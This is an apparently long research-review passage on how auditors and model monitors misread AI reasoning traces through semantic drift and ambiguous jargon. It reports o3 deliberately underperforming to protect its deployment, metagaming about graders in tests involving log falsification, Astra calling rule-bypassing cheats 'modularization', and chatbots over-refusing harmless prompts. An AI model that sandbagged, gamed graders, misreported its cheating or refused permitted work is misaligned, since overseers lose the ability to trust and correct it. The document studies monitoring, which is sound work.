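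There are reasons to be cautious about the expertise result. Students got 79% of the physics questions right, so on average they made only three or four mistakes on the 16 physics texts. Because the questions were true-or-false, they probably made about as many lucky guesses, which makes each student's gamma unreliable. The participants were students with varying knowledge of physics rather than professionals, and the texts were introductory.

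Other findings are mixed. In a 1981 study by Bradley, which Glenberg and Epstein describe, undergraduates ranked their knowledge of 12 subjects and took a short test in each. They did better in the subjects they ranked highly, but were also more confident in their wrong answers there. Later studies by Schraw (1997) and by Winne and Muis (2003) found no evidence that the accuracy of people's self-judgements depends on the subject. Expertise may therefore not make self-judgement worse, but this research gives an audit team little reason to expect it to help.

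### Experts from a neighbouring field

Some words have different technical senses in different fields. Suppose an agent has built a forecast of which patients will miss their appointments, and writes, "Sensitivity is low, so I'm going ahead." In medicine, sensitivity is the share of people with a condition that a test detects. A doctor could conclude that the forecast misses most of the patients who won't turn up and that the agent is being reckless. But people who build forecasts also use "sensitivity" for how much a result changes when they alter an assumption, and low sensitivity in that sense is a good reason to go ahead.

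The doctor's mistake may be harder to catch than a layperson's. A warning that some familiar words have technical senses wouldn't help, because the doctor already has a technical sense in mind, and the medical setting seems to confirm it. The machine learning specialist in the trace described earlier makes the same kind of error by reading "poisoned" as a reference to tampered training data.

The closest evidence is about standards of proof rather than word meanings. In the study of 109 mathematicians, Inglis and colleagues found that applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the calculus argument. Those who accepted it usually stood by their verdict after reading a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. If specialists in neighbouring fields misread technical words in the same way, one objection may not change their minds.

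### Experts who don't notice their own jargon

A specialist who reads a trace correctly can still cause false comprehension in the people who read the audit report. A statistician knows what "The effect is significant" means and may copy the sentence into a summary for the clinics' managers. The managers then read the same ambiguous word without the p-value that might have helped them recognize it as a technical term.

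Gotlieb and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, which they call "jargon oblivion": health professionals intend to avoid jargon but often use it anyway. Professionals may assume that patients know the terms, or may not recognise them as jargon. Gotlieb and colleagues think professionals are likely to miss phrases like "grossly intact", because the words don't look technical.

Even training aimed at jargon may change little. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* (Coleman and Lin, 2026) examined 421 messages that nine first-year doctors sent to patients in the three months before and after a course on clear communication. Unexplained jargon fell from 7.2 to 6.3 terms per 100 words, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The study had no comparison group, so the doctors might have improved without the course. The rates also include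 words that probably confuse few people, such as "doctor", because Coleman and Lin had no accepted way to decide which terms patients would know.

They did count ordinary words with a special medical use. "Admitted", for example, can mean "put in the hospital" or "confessed". The course's writing exercise underlined words of three or more syllables but did not otherwise mark jargon. That method would highlight "admitted" but miss "shock", which in medicine means a dangerous failure of blood flow.

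### Which expertise an auditor needs

When an agent takes a term from a field's vocabulary, the auditor needs to know that field, which may not be the one the task is about, as in the clinic trace. The auditor should also know enough about neighbouring fields to notice when a word has several technical senses, as the mathematician did with the logarithm. An audit team could test candidates by asking what particular passages mean and what follows from them, instead of relying on how confident the candidates are.

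No existing expertise covers a meaning that only one model uses. Statisticians can learn the technical sense of "biased" from textbooks and from colleagues who correct them, but no course could have taught anyone what an OpenAI model had come to mean by "watchers" and "scoreboard". METR's investigators specialise in AI systems, yet they misread the agent name "PHASEONE". In a test on reasoning traces, described in a later section, a technical background did not help readers either.

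The closest thing to an expert on such a usage is someone who has compared many of that model's traces with what the model did. This knowledge may not apply to another model, and it can become outdated if further training changes the word's meaning again. A machine learning specialist can still check the methods in the trace, but may read the model's word in the sense used in the field. They could easily take "aggregator", for instance, to mean a component that combines the outputs of several models.

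## Ordinary words that change meaning in AI reasoning traces

The clearest evidence of semantic drift comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI compared traces from successive versions of the model during a part of its reinforcement learning that came before any safety training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. They looked most closely at five test scenarios. In one, the model had recorded values above a permitted limit and could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. A supervisor who checks the log is part of that story, but a program at OpenAI that scores the model's answer is outside it.

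Early traces seldom contained "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". As training went on, these words became more common, and a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the task. Schoen describes the change in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. At first, a "watcher" might be something within the task that checked the answer to one problem. Later, the model wrote more and more about watchers who might judge its answers in general.

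Suppose the agent in the clinic trace had written, "I'm rounding the rates so the aggregator accepts them." An auditor would probably picture a program that combines the clinics' figures and rejects long decimals. But if the model had come to use "aggregator" for whatever scores its work, the sentence would make just as much sense, and it would mean that the model was adjusting its results to get a better grade.

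### Why word counts miss some changes

To find odd vocabulary, the researchers compared how often words appeared in the traces and in general web text, and picked out the extreme outliers. According to Schoen, the web text dates from 2017, before language models could have influenced it much. The method works well for words that hardly anyone would use in the context. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the blogger 1a3orn (2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times more common in o3's traces on science questions than in ordinary human text.

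Word counts can't show that a word's meaning has changed. Suppose "scoreboard" appears five times per million words on the web and 20 times per million in a model's traces, both early and late in training. The ratio is 4 each time, which is unremarkable next to 8,344. But if 10% of the early uses and 80% of the late ones refer to the model's own grading, the word's meaning has largely changed. In o3's traces, "scoreboard" also became more common, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya still needed extensive manual review to spot it.

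The words "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" sometimes appeared in passages of reasoning traces that had broken down into near-nonsense. An auditor who sees "disclaim" repeated ten times knows that they don't understand it. "Watchers" is more likely to cause false comprehension because the sentence around it usually makes sense.

One passage that 1a3orn quotes shows how easily readers supply a meaning. The model is considering whether to give deliberately poor predictions while trying to "appear plausible to watchers", who might run tests. 1a3orn took the watchers to be people who might read the trace. One commenter thought the word was obviously religious and compared it with stories about mind readers who police morality. Another replied that the basic meaning, somebody reading the trace, made perfect sense. Since the passage mentions tests, the watchers could also be people who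 would check the predictions without ever seeing the trace. The commenters disagreed about the meaning, but neither said the word was unclear.

### The model judge could misread the words too

Schoen says that a language model judged whether each use of "watchers" or "scoreboard" referred to something outside the story. If this judge mislabelled 10% of the uses in each direction, a real rise in outside references from 10% to 80% of uses would look like a rise from 18% to 74%. Errors at a constant rate would make the trend look smaller but couldn't create one.

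If a judge misread "scoreboard" more often as training went on, it could exaggerate any rise in the model's references to OpenAI's grading. This might happen because the model wrote more about grading in general later in training, and a judge that relied on the surrounding text might assume that "scoreboard" meant OpenAI's grading even where the model meant a scoreboard in the task. People could check this by labelling a sample of passages from early and late in training without knowing which were which.

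Schoen and Nitishinskaya did find signs of error in a related classification. Awareness of being in an alignment test is one kind of metagaming, so any passage labeled as showing that awareness should also be labeled as metagaming. A few passages received only the awareness label, which the researchers attributed to ambiguous wording. One said, "Historically tasks of this game revolve around ethical decision".

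The same difficulty affects claims that metagaming has gone away. In the scenario about the log, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in this stage of training to 2.7% in the version OpenAI released. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down. The measured share would also fall if the model had switched to words the grader didn't recognise.

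### "Redwood", "reward" and "score"

The traces also contained names and technical terms with loose meanings. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR reported that the model sometimes realised it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to other organisations, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, the name appeared even more often than "OpenAI".

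If a reader takes "Redwood" as the name of an organisation, the sentence makes sense but contains a false claim. If the word just means "a safety test", the sentence may not make that claim. But this looser meaning is also uncertain, because the uses varied and were only broadly related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

In a scenario about a survey, the model wrote about maximising its "final reward" and then about its "grade", using both terms more or less interchangeably with "score". To a machine learning specialist, reward is the signal that changes a model during training, while a score may only measure how well it did. The specialist could conclude from "reward" that the model thought it was in training. A layperson who took all three words to mean "a good result" might come closer to what the model meant.

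In another trace, the model called the same situation both an "evaluation" and a "training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore defined metagaming so that a reader doesn't have to decide which of the two the model thinks it is in. The broader category loses some detail, but it avoids relying on a distinction that models don't make consistently in their traces.

### What a practised reader can understand

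Schoen, who a colleague says may have read more raw reasoning traces than anyone else, still finds many terms in them hard to interpret. He says the model often uses these terms in a way close enough to English that "you can almost understand it". He roughly estimates that some of the stranger terms make good sense a third of the time and little sense the rest.

Schoen and his colleagues first hoped to make a dictionary of the model's terms, but the meanings depended too much on context. "Illusions" was sometimes clear, as when the model wrote about creating illusions of passing a test. Its meaning never seemed unrelated to the ordinary one, but the word didn't consistently mean that the model was hiding something. Schoen warns that the uses he understands are the ones closest to ordinary English, so they may be a poor guide to the others.

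The word "remember" also misled the researchers at first. The model often wrote that it remembered a task from training, sometimes insisting that it had seen the exact prompt before. The researchers thought this might be true until they noticed that it made such claims all the time, including about prompts it couldn't have seen. Schoen now thinks that "remember" often indicates a loose association with similar material. An auditor who took the word literally could wrongly throw out a test, believing that the model had seen it in training.

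The model also seemed to use "myself" in an unusual sense, to mean the particular copy doing the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT. In a game where two players choose whether to cooperate, it reasoned that ChatGPT would probably cooperate because of its training, so "myself" could betray ChatGPT. A reader who assumes that "myself" and "ChatGPT" are the same would misunderstand who was playing against whom.

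Schoen says this ambiguity makes it hard to convince sceptics that a model has misbehaved, because somebody can usually find an innocent interpretation. He says that in tests of whether o3 would deliberately underperform, it gave five or more reasons for doing so in 50% to 60% of cases. The researchers learned more about its motive by changing the scenario one detail at a time than from its wording. They found that the model underperformed only when its own deployment or capabilities were at stake.

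### Is drift the default or an accident?

Researchers disagree about why the vocabulary changes. Schoen expects drift when developers reward only the final answer, because the model has room to write more than it needs and nothing keeps its wording close to standard English. He compares the result to the shorthand people use in notes to themselves.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this idea into mathematical form. In their analysis, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For a question *x*, the expected reward is the model's probability of giving the right answer *y*, added up over every trace *z* that it might write:

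π(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*y* | *x*, *z*) · π(*z* | *x*)

When only answers are rewarded, two models that are right equally often earn the same reward, whatever their traces look like. Sullivan and Koller measure drift by how far the model's probabilities diverge from those of human text. They prove that rewarding answers alone sets no upper limit on this divergence. Training a model to imitate worked examples does set a limit, because the examples include the reasoning. They acknowledge that their proof shows only that drift can happen.

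They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may have to accept more drift to get better models. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time and give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A model that writes the same traces as people has a drift of about 1.2 if it is right 99% of the time, and about 3.0 if it is right 99.99% of the time.

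Sullivan and Koller count this as drift because the same trace now leads to a different answer, so it no longer means what it did. That may be fair when a model writes faulty reasoning and then gives a correct answer. But a model that always wrote clear and correct English would also count as drifting if people rarely wrote so well. The proof therefore doesn't show that better models must use words in new senses.

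Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on grade-school math problems, some by reinforcement learning and some on worked examples. For two of them, reinforcement learning made the traces harder for other models to follow. The third, Qwen, showed almost no difference. It could already solve about 61% of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. This fits their hypothesis that drift arises when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning.

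Each of the two models that drifted was trained more than once, and the resulting versions also had a harder time following one another's traces. If larger models behave the same way, a list of the special meanings one model gives to words may not fit another model, even one that started from the same point and trained on the same problems. But this experiment didn't track the meanings of individual words, and a trace can become harder to follow while every word keeps its usual sense. In one example, a model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could be drift or a small model's mistake.

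Evidence from other companies' models is mixed. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Sullivan and Koller aren't sure that this counts as drift, since bilingual people also mix languages. Meta reported that gibberish usually lowers a model's reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later if some traces containing it happen to succeed.

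Sceptics think the strangest vocabulary is an accident of how OpenAI trained a few related models. They say models from most other companies write much closer to ordinary English. Schoen himself says that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b didn't have the same degraded language. Some habits, such as announcing an answer with "let's craft", have lasted through several generations of OpenAI's models. Training may keep producing these habits, or newer models may have learned them from older models' traces.

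Readable traces don't prove that words have kept their ordinary meanings, because a company may have trained its model to write standard English. For this reason, Schoen is more suspicious of polished reasoning than of messy reasoning. But if messy traces count as evidence of drift and tidy ones as evidence of hidden training, no trace could count against his view. To test it, researchers would need to know what pressure each company put on the wording.

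The two sides also disagree partly because they are talking about different problems. Better training might get rid of long runs of "illusions" without preventing gradual changes in the meaning of "watchers". The gradual changes matter more for false comprehension.

### Some repeated words may mean nothing

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange wording, several of which could operate at once. Each leads to different expectations.

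| Possible cause | What one would expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Removing the strange words makes the model much worse | A 2025 study by Jose found that removing unreadable passages considerably harmed performance |
| Accidental by-products of training | Removing them makes little or no difference | Some passages repeat a few words many times with no apparent purpose |
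| A break from repetitive thinking | The words come in long runs, followed by a fresh approach | One trace repeats "disclaim" and other words, then says "Let's step back" |
| Deliberate concealment | The words are more common where people are likely to be checking | "Marinade" was more common on science questions than in alignment tests |
| Random drift | Penalising strange language costs nothing | DeepSeek's penalty for mixing languages slightly reduced performance |
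| Conflicting habits | Strange wording appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase greatly during training | Schoen saw large increases during training |

The second explanation depends on how reinforcement learning assigns credit. When an attempt succeeds, training makes everything the model wrote in it a little more likely, including words that didn't help. If the model happened to repeat "illusions" after some good reasoning, it may learn to repeat the word whenever it reasons that way. 1a3orn calls such habits "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for features that arise as side effects of others.

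A word might help the model without meaning anything. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, a researcher who posts as Jozdien suggested that strange words may give a model more steps in which to compute, so removing them would make it slightly worse. Removing them also leaves the model with text unlike what it normally writes, which could harm performance even if the words did nothing. Jose's result therefore doesn't prove that the passages had a meaning a reader could recover.

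Schoen combines several of these causes. He guesses that training first makes the model repeat certain words, and that the model sometimes finds a use for them later. An auditor may therefore correctly work out what "illusions" means in one passage, then misread the next passage, where the word means nothing.

The figures for "marinade" are evidence that the word wasn't used for deliberate concealment, but they don't cover other words. "Marinade" was 6,943 times more common in alignment tests than in human text, and 8,344 times more common on science questions. An ordinary word would be better for hiding something, and this comparison wouldn't detect it.

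### Words that affect models in unexpected ways

A familiar word can also influence a model in a way that its human meaning doesn't explain. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's small model Gemma an invented word. They adjusted only the numbers that represented the word, until Gemma replied with a single sentence when asked for the kind of answer the word described. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack".

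The researchers tested the suggestion on the original model by adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary requests. Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The phrase also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they have similar effects on models but look unrelated to people. In another test, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made its replies more flattering.

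Some of the synonyms Gemma suggested had little effect, such as "solitary" and "lone" for an invented word that made it overuse "like". The researchers didn't ask people what a "lack answer" might be, and some might have guessed that it meant a meagre one. The experiments show that a model can respond to a common English word in a way that readers couldn't predict from a dictionary. They concerned words in a user's request, so they don't show that a model uses "lack" to mean "brief" in its own reasoning.

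*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. An auditor would at least see that a new word needs a definition.

### Newer models

Schoen says users of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable complain that the models develop their own terminology during long tasks. People have nicknamed one such style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. According to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Claudish packs complicated relationships into short statements with expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. A reader who isn't a programmer knows the word "land", but not that it can mean adding code to a shared project.

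This example comes from text that users see, which may differ from the reasoning behind it. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) also studies text that users see, in this case AI-generated conversations. Compared with paraphrases, the models overused rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and other constructions that are hard to process. The researchers attribute this to a pressure for information density, in a passage quoted in the Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026). Readers who are slowed down by such text at least have a chance to notice that something is wrong.

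Some reasoning traces from Anthropic's models are obviously strange. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces one from the system card (a report on a model's safety and abilities) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The trace runs together playing-card symbols, skulls and a long "AAAARGH". During long stretches of reinforcement learning, the models sometimes used invented jargon and odd punctuation, but they returned to normal language when they answered people.

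OpenAI used another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to look for metagaming in GPT-6 Astra's traces. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a slight increase in metagaming during training, which varied between datasets. OpenAI acknowledges that these judgements depend on interpreting the trace and can't show what caused the model's behaviour. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. If Astra uses words like "evaluation" and "training" as loosely as Schoen says other models do, such rates will depend partly on how the reader interprets those words.

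OpenAI also gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly, and the two models tended to describe their cheating differently. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a restriction. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary "modularization", which means dividing a program into separate parts. OpenAI calls this "mildly euphemistic" and doesn't consider it proof that the model was hiding anything. The word may not have changed its meaning, but an auditor who took it at face value would still approve a step that broke the rules.

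The monitor made the opposite mistake with some of Sol's traces. It flagged legitimate solutions because the reasoning mentioned suspicious-looking steps, including temporary hacks that the model later undid.

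## How language models read words with two meanings

The phrase "biased estimator" almost certainly appears many times in a model monitor's training data, so the monitor has an advantage over an auditor who never learned the technical sense of "biased". But it still has to pick the right sense in a particular sentence, and like a person, it can mistakenly pick the more common one.

A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers. At this stage, "biased" gets the same numbers in a complaint about a referee as in a paper about estimators. Each layer of the network then adjusts them using the numbers for other tokens, so the word "estimator" can shift the numbers for "biased" towards its statistical sense. In most language models, these adjustments draw only on earlier text. If the clue comes after the ambiguous word, as in the sentence about the crowded ball, the model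 can combine the two only once it reaches the clue.

Models learn to make these adjustments by predicting text, which gives them much more practice with common meanings than with rare ones. Suppose "shot" means a rocket launch in one of every 1,000 uses. A model that always got that meaning wrong would still do well on the other 999 uses, so training does little to teach it the exception.

Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) show in *BALANCER* how further training can make this worse. They trained three small models to choose word senses, using large collections of labelled examples, mostly of common senses. They then tested the models on ordinary text and on 370 examples of rare and specialist senses. They scored the models by F1, which equals the percentage correct when a model answers every question.

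| Model | Ordinary text, before and after training | Rare and specialist senses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.1 → 76.2 | 47.1 → 23.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.8 → 76.2 | 62.9 → 29.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 46.5 → 76.6 | 43.2 → 35.6 |

Two of the three models lost more than half their score on the rare senses, but a developer who tested only on ordinary text would think all three had improved.

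Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 76.8 on the rare senses without help. When Sumanathilaka and colleagues gave it example sentences that covered some senses better than others, its score fell to 70.3. When they gave it the same number of examples for every sense, the score rose to 86.0. The model could evidently recognise many of the rare senses once the common ones no longer dominated.

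### Choosing a sense from a list

Newer models do much better. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models on 4,861 words in context. For each word, the model had to choose from the possible senses listed in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 95.6% right, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.9%. The differences between these three are small enough to be due to chance. Phi 4 Mini, a small model, got 64.0%.

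Always picking the most common sense would have scored 61.6%, so a less common sense was correct for about 38% of the words. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors were among those words, it would have got at least 88% of them right. The most common sense was normally listed first, but shuffling the senses hardly changed the leading models' accuracy, so they were not just favouring the top of the list.

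Some older systems may favour common senses because the people who labelled their training data chose the first-listed sense too often. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel a standard training collection of 226,036 hand-labelled words. It disagreed with 21% of the labels and chose the first-listed sense less often than the human labellers had. When three older systems were retrained on the new labels, their scores on tests labelled by other people rose by 12 to 18 percentage points for less common senses and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for the most common ones.

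The leading models did much worse on 307 difficult words, with accuracy between 65% and 68%. These were words for which the models had disagreed with the earlier labels and at least two of three professional lexicographers had agreed on an answer. WordNet's distinctions between senses are often very fine, and all three lexicographers agreed on only 35.5% of the 363 words they reviewed. When the researchers merged nearly identical senses, accuracy on the difficult words rose to about 87%. But merging senses could hide errors that matter in an audit, because the two senses of a word like "biased" can be closely related.

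The task was also easier than reading a trace. Philippov and colleagues call their scores a ceiling because the models were given the possible senses. The models also didn't have to detect when the right sense was missing. In a passage about an "input field" on a computer screen, WordNet offered only an economic sense of "input" and an electronic one. Two of the lexicographers answered that no sense fitted. The models had to choose from the list anyway, under instructions that included "Do not hedge", so they couldn't report that they didn't understand a word.

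### Specialist vocabulary

A model with broad knowledge of a field's vocabulary may still misjudge its terms. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a subtly wrong version of each by replacing key words or removing a phrase. They asked models whether each definition was correct.

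Five of the six model setups rejected at least 89% of the wrong definitions, but accepted only 16% to 38% of the correct ones. The sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 75% of the correct definitions and 37% of the wrong ones. These results may understate how well the models can judge definitions, because the prompt printed in the paper has a place for the definition but none for the term. Without the term, there is no way to tell whether a definition such as "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" is correct.

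One of the errors is more worrying for oversight. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues removed the last four words. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition, and its explanation described a failure of the primary element, restoring the missing words from its own knowledge. A monitor that did this with a trace could report what a competent agent would have meant instead of what the agent wrote. Someone reading only the monitor's report would not know that anything was missing.

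Models have more trouble with terms that are rare in any sense. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested translations of the ancient physician Galen. The models handled relatively common technical terms such as *dunamis* ("capacity") but consistently struggled with obscure ones. In the two passages where translation failed catastrophically, over 40% of the vocabulary was rare or absent in a large collection of mostly literary Greek. No other passage exceeded 24%.

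A word's common meaning can come from another language. The German word *Angel*, for example, means "fishing rod" but looks like the English word "angel". According to *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026), earlier research found that models given such words tend towards the meaning in the language with more training text, usually English.

### Chess comments and "killing" a process

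Some automated systems have raised false alarms by reading technical words in their everyday senses. In 2020, YouTube briefly banned the chess commentator Antonio Radić, who suspected that the phrase "black against white" was to blame. In chess, black always plays against white, and players routinely talk of attacks, threats and captures. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, investigated whether hate speech classifiers could misread such language. They collected 681,995 comments from five popular chess channels and published 1,000 that existing classifiers had flagged as hate speech but human annotators found harmless.

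These comments show that the problem existed, but not how common it was, because the researchers chose comments that a classifier had mislabeled. The classifiers were also much simpler than today's language models.

The XSTest benchmark (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) tests chatbots for a similar problem. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it as pairing harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill a process" (stop a program), with dangerous requests. It has 250 harmless and 200 dangerous prompts, according to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025). Later researchers have built larger sets, including one of 3,260 harmless prompts that look harmful. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a set of 580 prompts, with the words most likely to cause a refusal marked.

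Chatbots can still fail these tests. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained to meet harmful requests with a fixed refusal turned down 23 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (9.2%) and only 76% of its dangerous ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tested a range of models on newly generated harmless questions about sensitive subjects. On average, they refused 16.3% of questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% about illegal activities. Models that did well on this test did not reliably do well on XSTest, so the two may measure different kinds of overcaution.

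A refusal doesn't prove that a model misread a word. The model might correctly read "kill" as "stop" but refuse because its training made it cautious about the word or the subject. XSTest also includes prompts about privacy, which don't need to contain a word with two meanings.

In Philippov and colleagues' test of word senses, a safety filter on Claude Fable 5 blocked 297 of the 4,861 questions, although they asked only what a word meant. Of the blocked questions, 289 came from two documents. This suggests that the filter was reacting to the subject of the text, since blocks caused by particular words should have been scattered across the test. An audit team that sees a monitor flag many harmless traces should therefore not assume that vocabulary is the cause.

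These tests mostly measure false alarms. They don't cover the opposite error, where a monitor misses the worrying special sense of a harmless-looking word. For example, a monitor could correctly answer every question about killing processes and still miss the special sense of "aggregator".

### When the text gives a word a new meaning

Agents sometimes give familiar words new meanings during a task, as agents in METR's investigation did with "causal" and "poisoned". A monitor then has to follow the definition in the text instead of the one it learned in training.

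Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this on the medium-sized model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 870 pairings of 30 common words. In their example, they tell the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across all pairings, the new definition raised the average probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

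The researchers then inserted a single sentence between the definition and the sentence to complete.

| Inserted sentence, after "letter" has been defined as "mouse" | Effect on the new definition |
|---|---|
| Uses "letter" for the animal ("The letter eats crumbs") | Almost none |
| Uses "letter" for something one mails | Weakened it, but "letter" stayed ahead |
| Uses "mouse" for the animal ("The mouse eats crumbs") | Reversed it, so "mouse" was ahead again |
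| Uses "mouse" for something one mails | Reversed it |

The situation in the third row could easily arise in a trace. An agent might write that it will call the grader "the aggregator", then slip back to "the grader" some steps later. A person would probably take the two terms as synonyms, but if a monitor behaved like this model, the slip could weaken or undo the definition.

When the experiment included no definition, a sentence like "The letter eats crumbs" had almost no effect on which word the model chose, so one odd use did not teach it the new meaning. This condition is closer to semantic drift, where the trace never defines the word, although a drifted word usually appears many times.

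Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only one model, which did not write out its reasoning first. They measured which word it would write next, not how it would interpret a word it read. A monitor could keep using the ordinary word and still understand the new one.

de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, used a test with a definite right answer. They gave models a table that assigned a word or punctuation mark to each digit and to the plus and equals signs, and asked them to do a sum written in that code. In one case, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. They used the same five sums throughout and changed only the code, so the arithmetic never got harder. The table gives the share of correct answers in 50 attempts.

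| What the coded sum looked like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a short answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

When the sum looked like a question with a short answer, R1 answered that question instead in 10% of attempts and gave a confused response in another 16%. It tried to work out the sum in the remaining 74%, but got nearly half of those wrong. The ordinary meanings seem to have interfered even when the model was following the definitions. A monitor could likewise acknowledge an agent's definition and still misapply it.

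The figures for GPT-4o and R1 are identical in four of the five rows. This may be a copying error, although the paper's discussion confirms R1's steep fall. OpenAI's o1 was barely affected, so the problem is not inevitable. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

A language model can read an old meaning into an invented word. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a test in which models had to define a placeholder word from one sentence. A version of Llama 3 sometimes used what it had already learned about "wug", a nonsense word that linguists have long used in experiments. For "he is always well-[new word]", it answered "a type of wug". A version of the same model trained on many such exercises answered "well-dressed".

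### Whether confidence reveals a wrong sense

If a monitor became less confident whenever it picked the wrong sense, an audit team could recheck its least confident verdicts. For models' answers in general, however, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, state that confidence poorly predicts whether a model will succeed. They also found signs that a model's internal activity partly distinguishes ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones. Training that used this distinction greatly improved calibration on question-answering tasks. A model may therefore have some information about an ambiguity that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

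"Confidence" can also mean different things. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states in words from the probability it assigns to each token. Either can be well calibrated while the other is not. An audit team that reads "I am 95% sure" in a monitor's report can't assume that the monitor's token probabilities were equally high.

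None of this shows whether a model becomes less confident when it gets a word's sense wrong. A model that never considered the technical sense might be just as confident, because it would be comparing only the other senses. People who misunderstood "radical surgery" were usually confident, possibly for the same reason.

A model's verdict can also leave out doubts that appear in its reasoning. Ejaz and colleagues examined 50 wrong definitions that Claude Opus 4.6 had accepted. In 62% of these cases, the model's explanation showed that it had noticed the flaw or at least engaged with it. Anyone who recorded only the verdict would have counted these as confident errors.

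Agreement among several models is not a reliable substitute for a confidence rating. Philippov and colleagues measured agreement on the difficult words with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With similar senses merged, the three leading models had a kappa of 0.93 with one another but only 0.81 with the lexicographers. For the phrase "negotiation text", all three models chose one sense of "negotiation" and all three lexicographers chose another. The researchers attribute these shared errors to overlapping training data, so agreement among three monitors provides less evidence than agreement among three independent readers would.

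### What a model monitor is likely to know

A model monitor should have its greatest advantage over a lay reader when a term is well established in a large field. Few of the Americans in Tromovitch's survey knew what scientists mean by "significant", while a leading model can draw on many papers that use the word that way. Its training also covers many fields, so it could consider both the medical and the forecasting senses of "sensitivity", while a doctor might think only of the medical one.

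This advantage is smaller for rarer terms and may disappear when another model gives a word its own meaning, as o3 did with "scoreboard" in its traces. Broad knowledge could even make the monitor's error harder to detect, because the monitor can always supply a plausible human meaning and explain it fluently.

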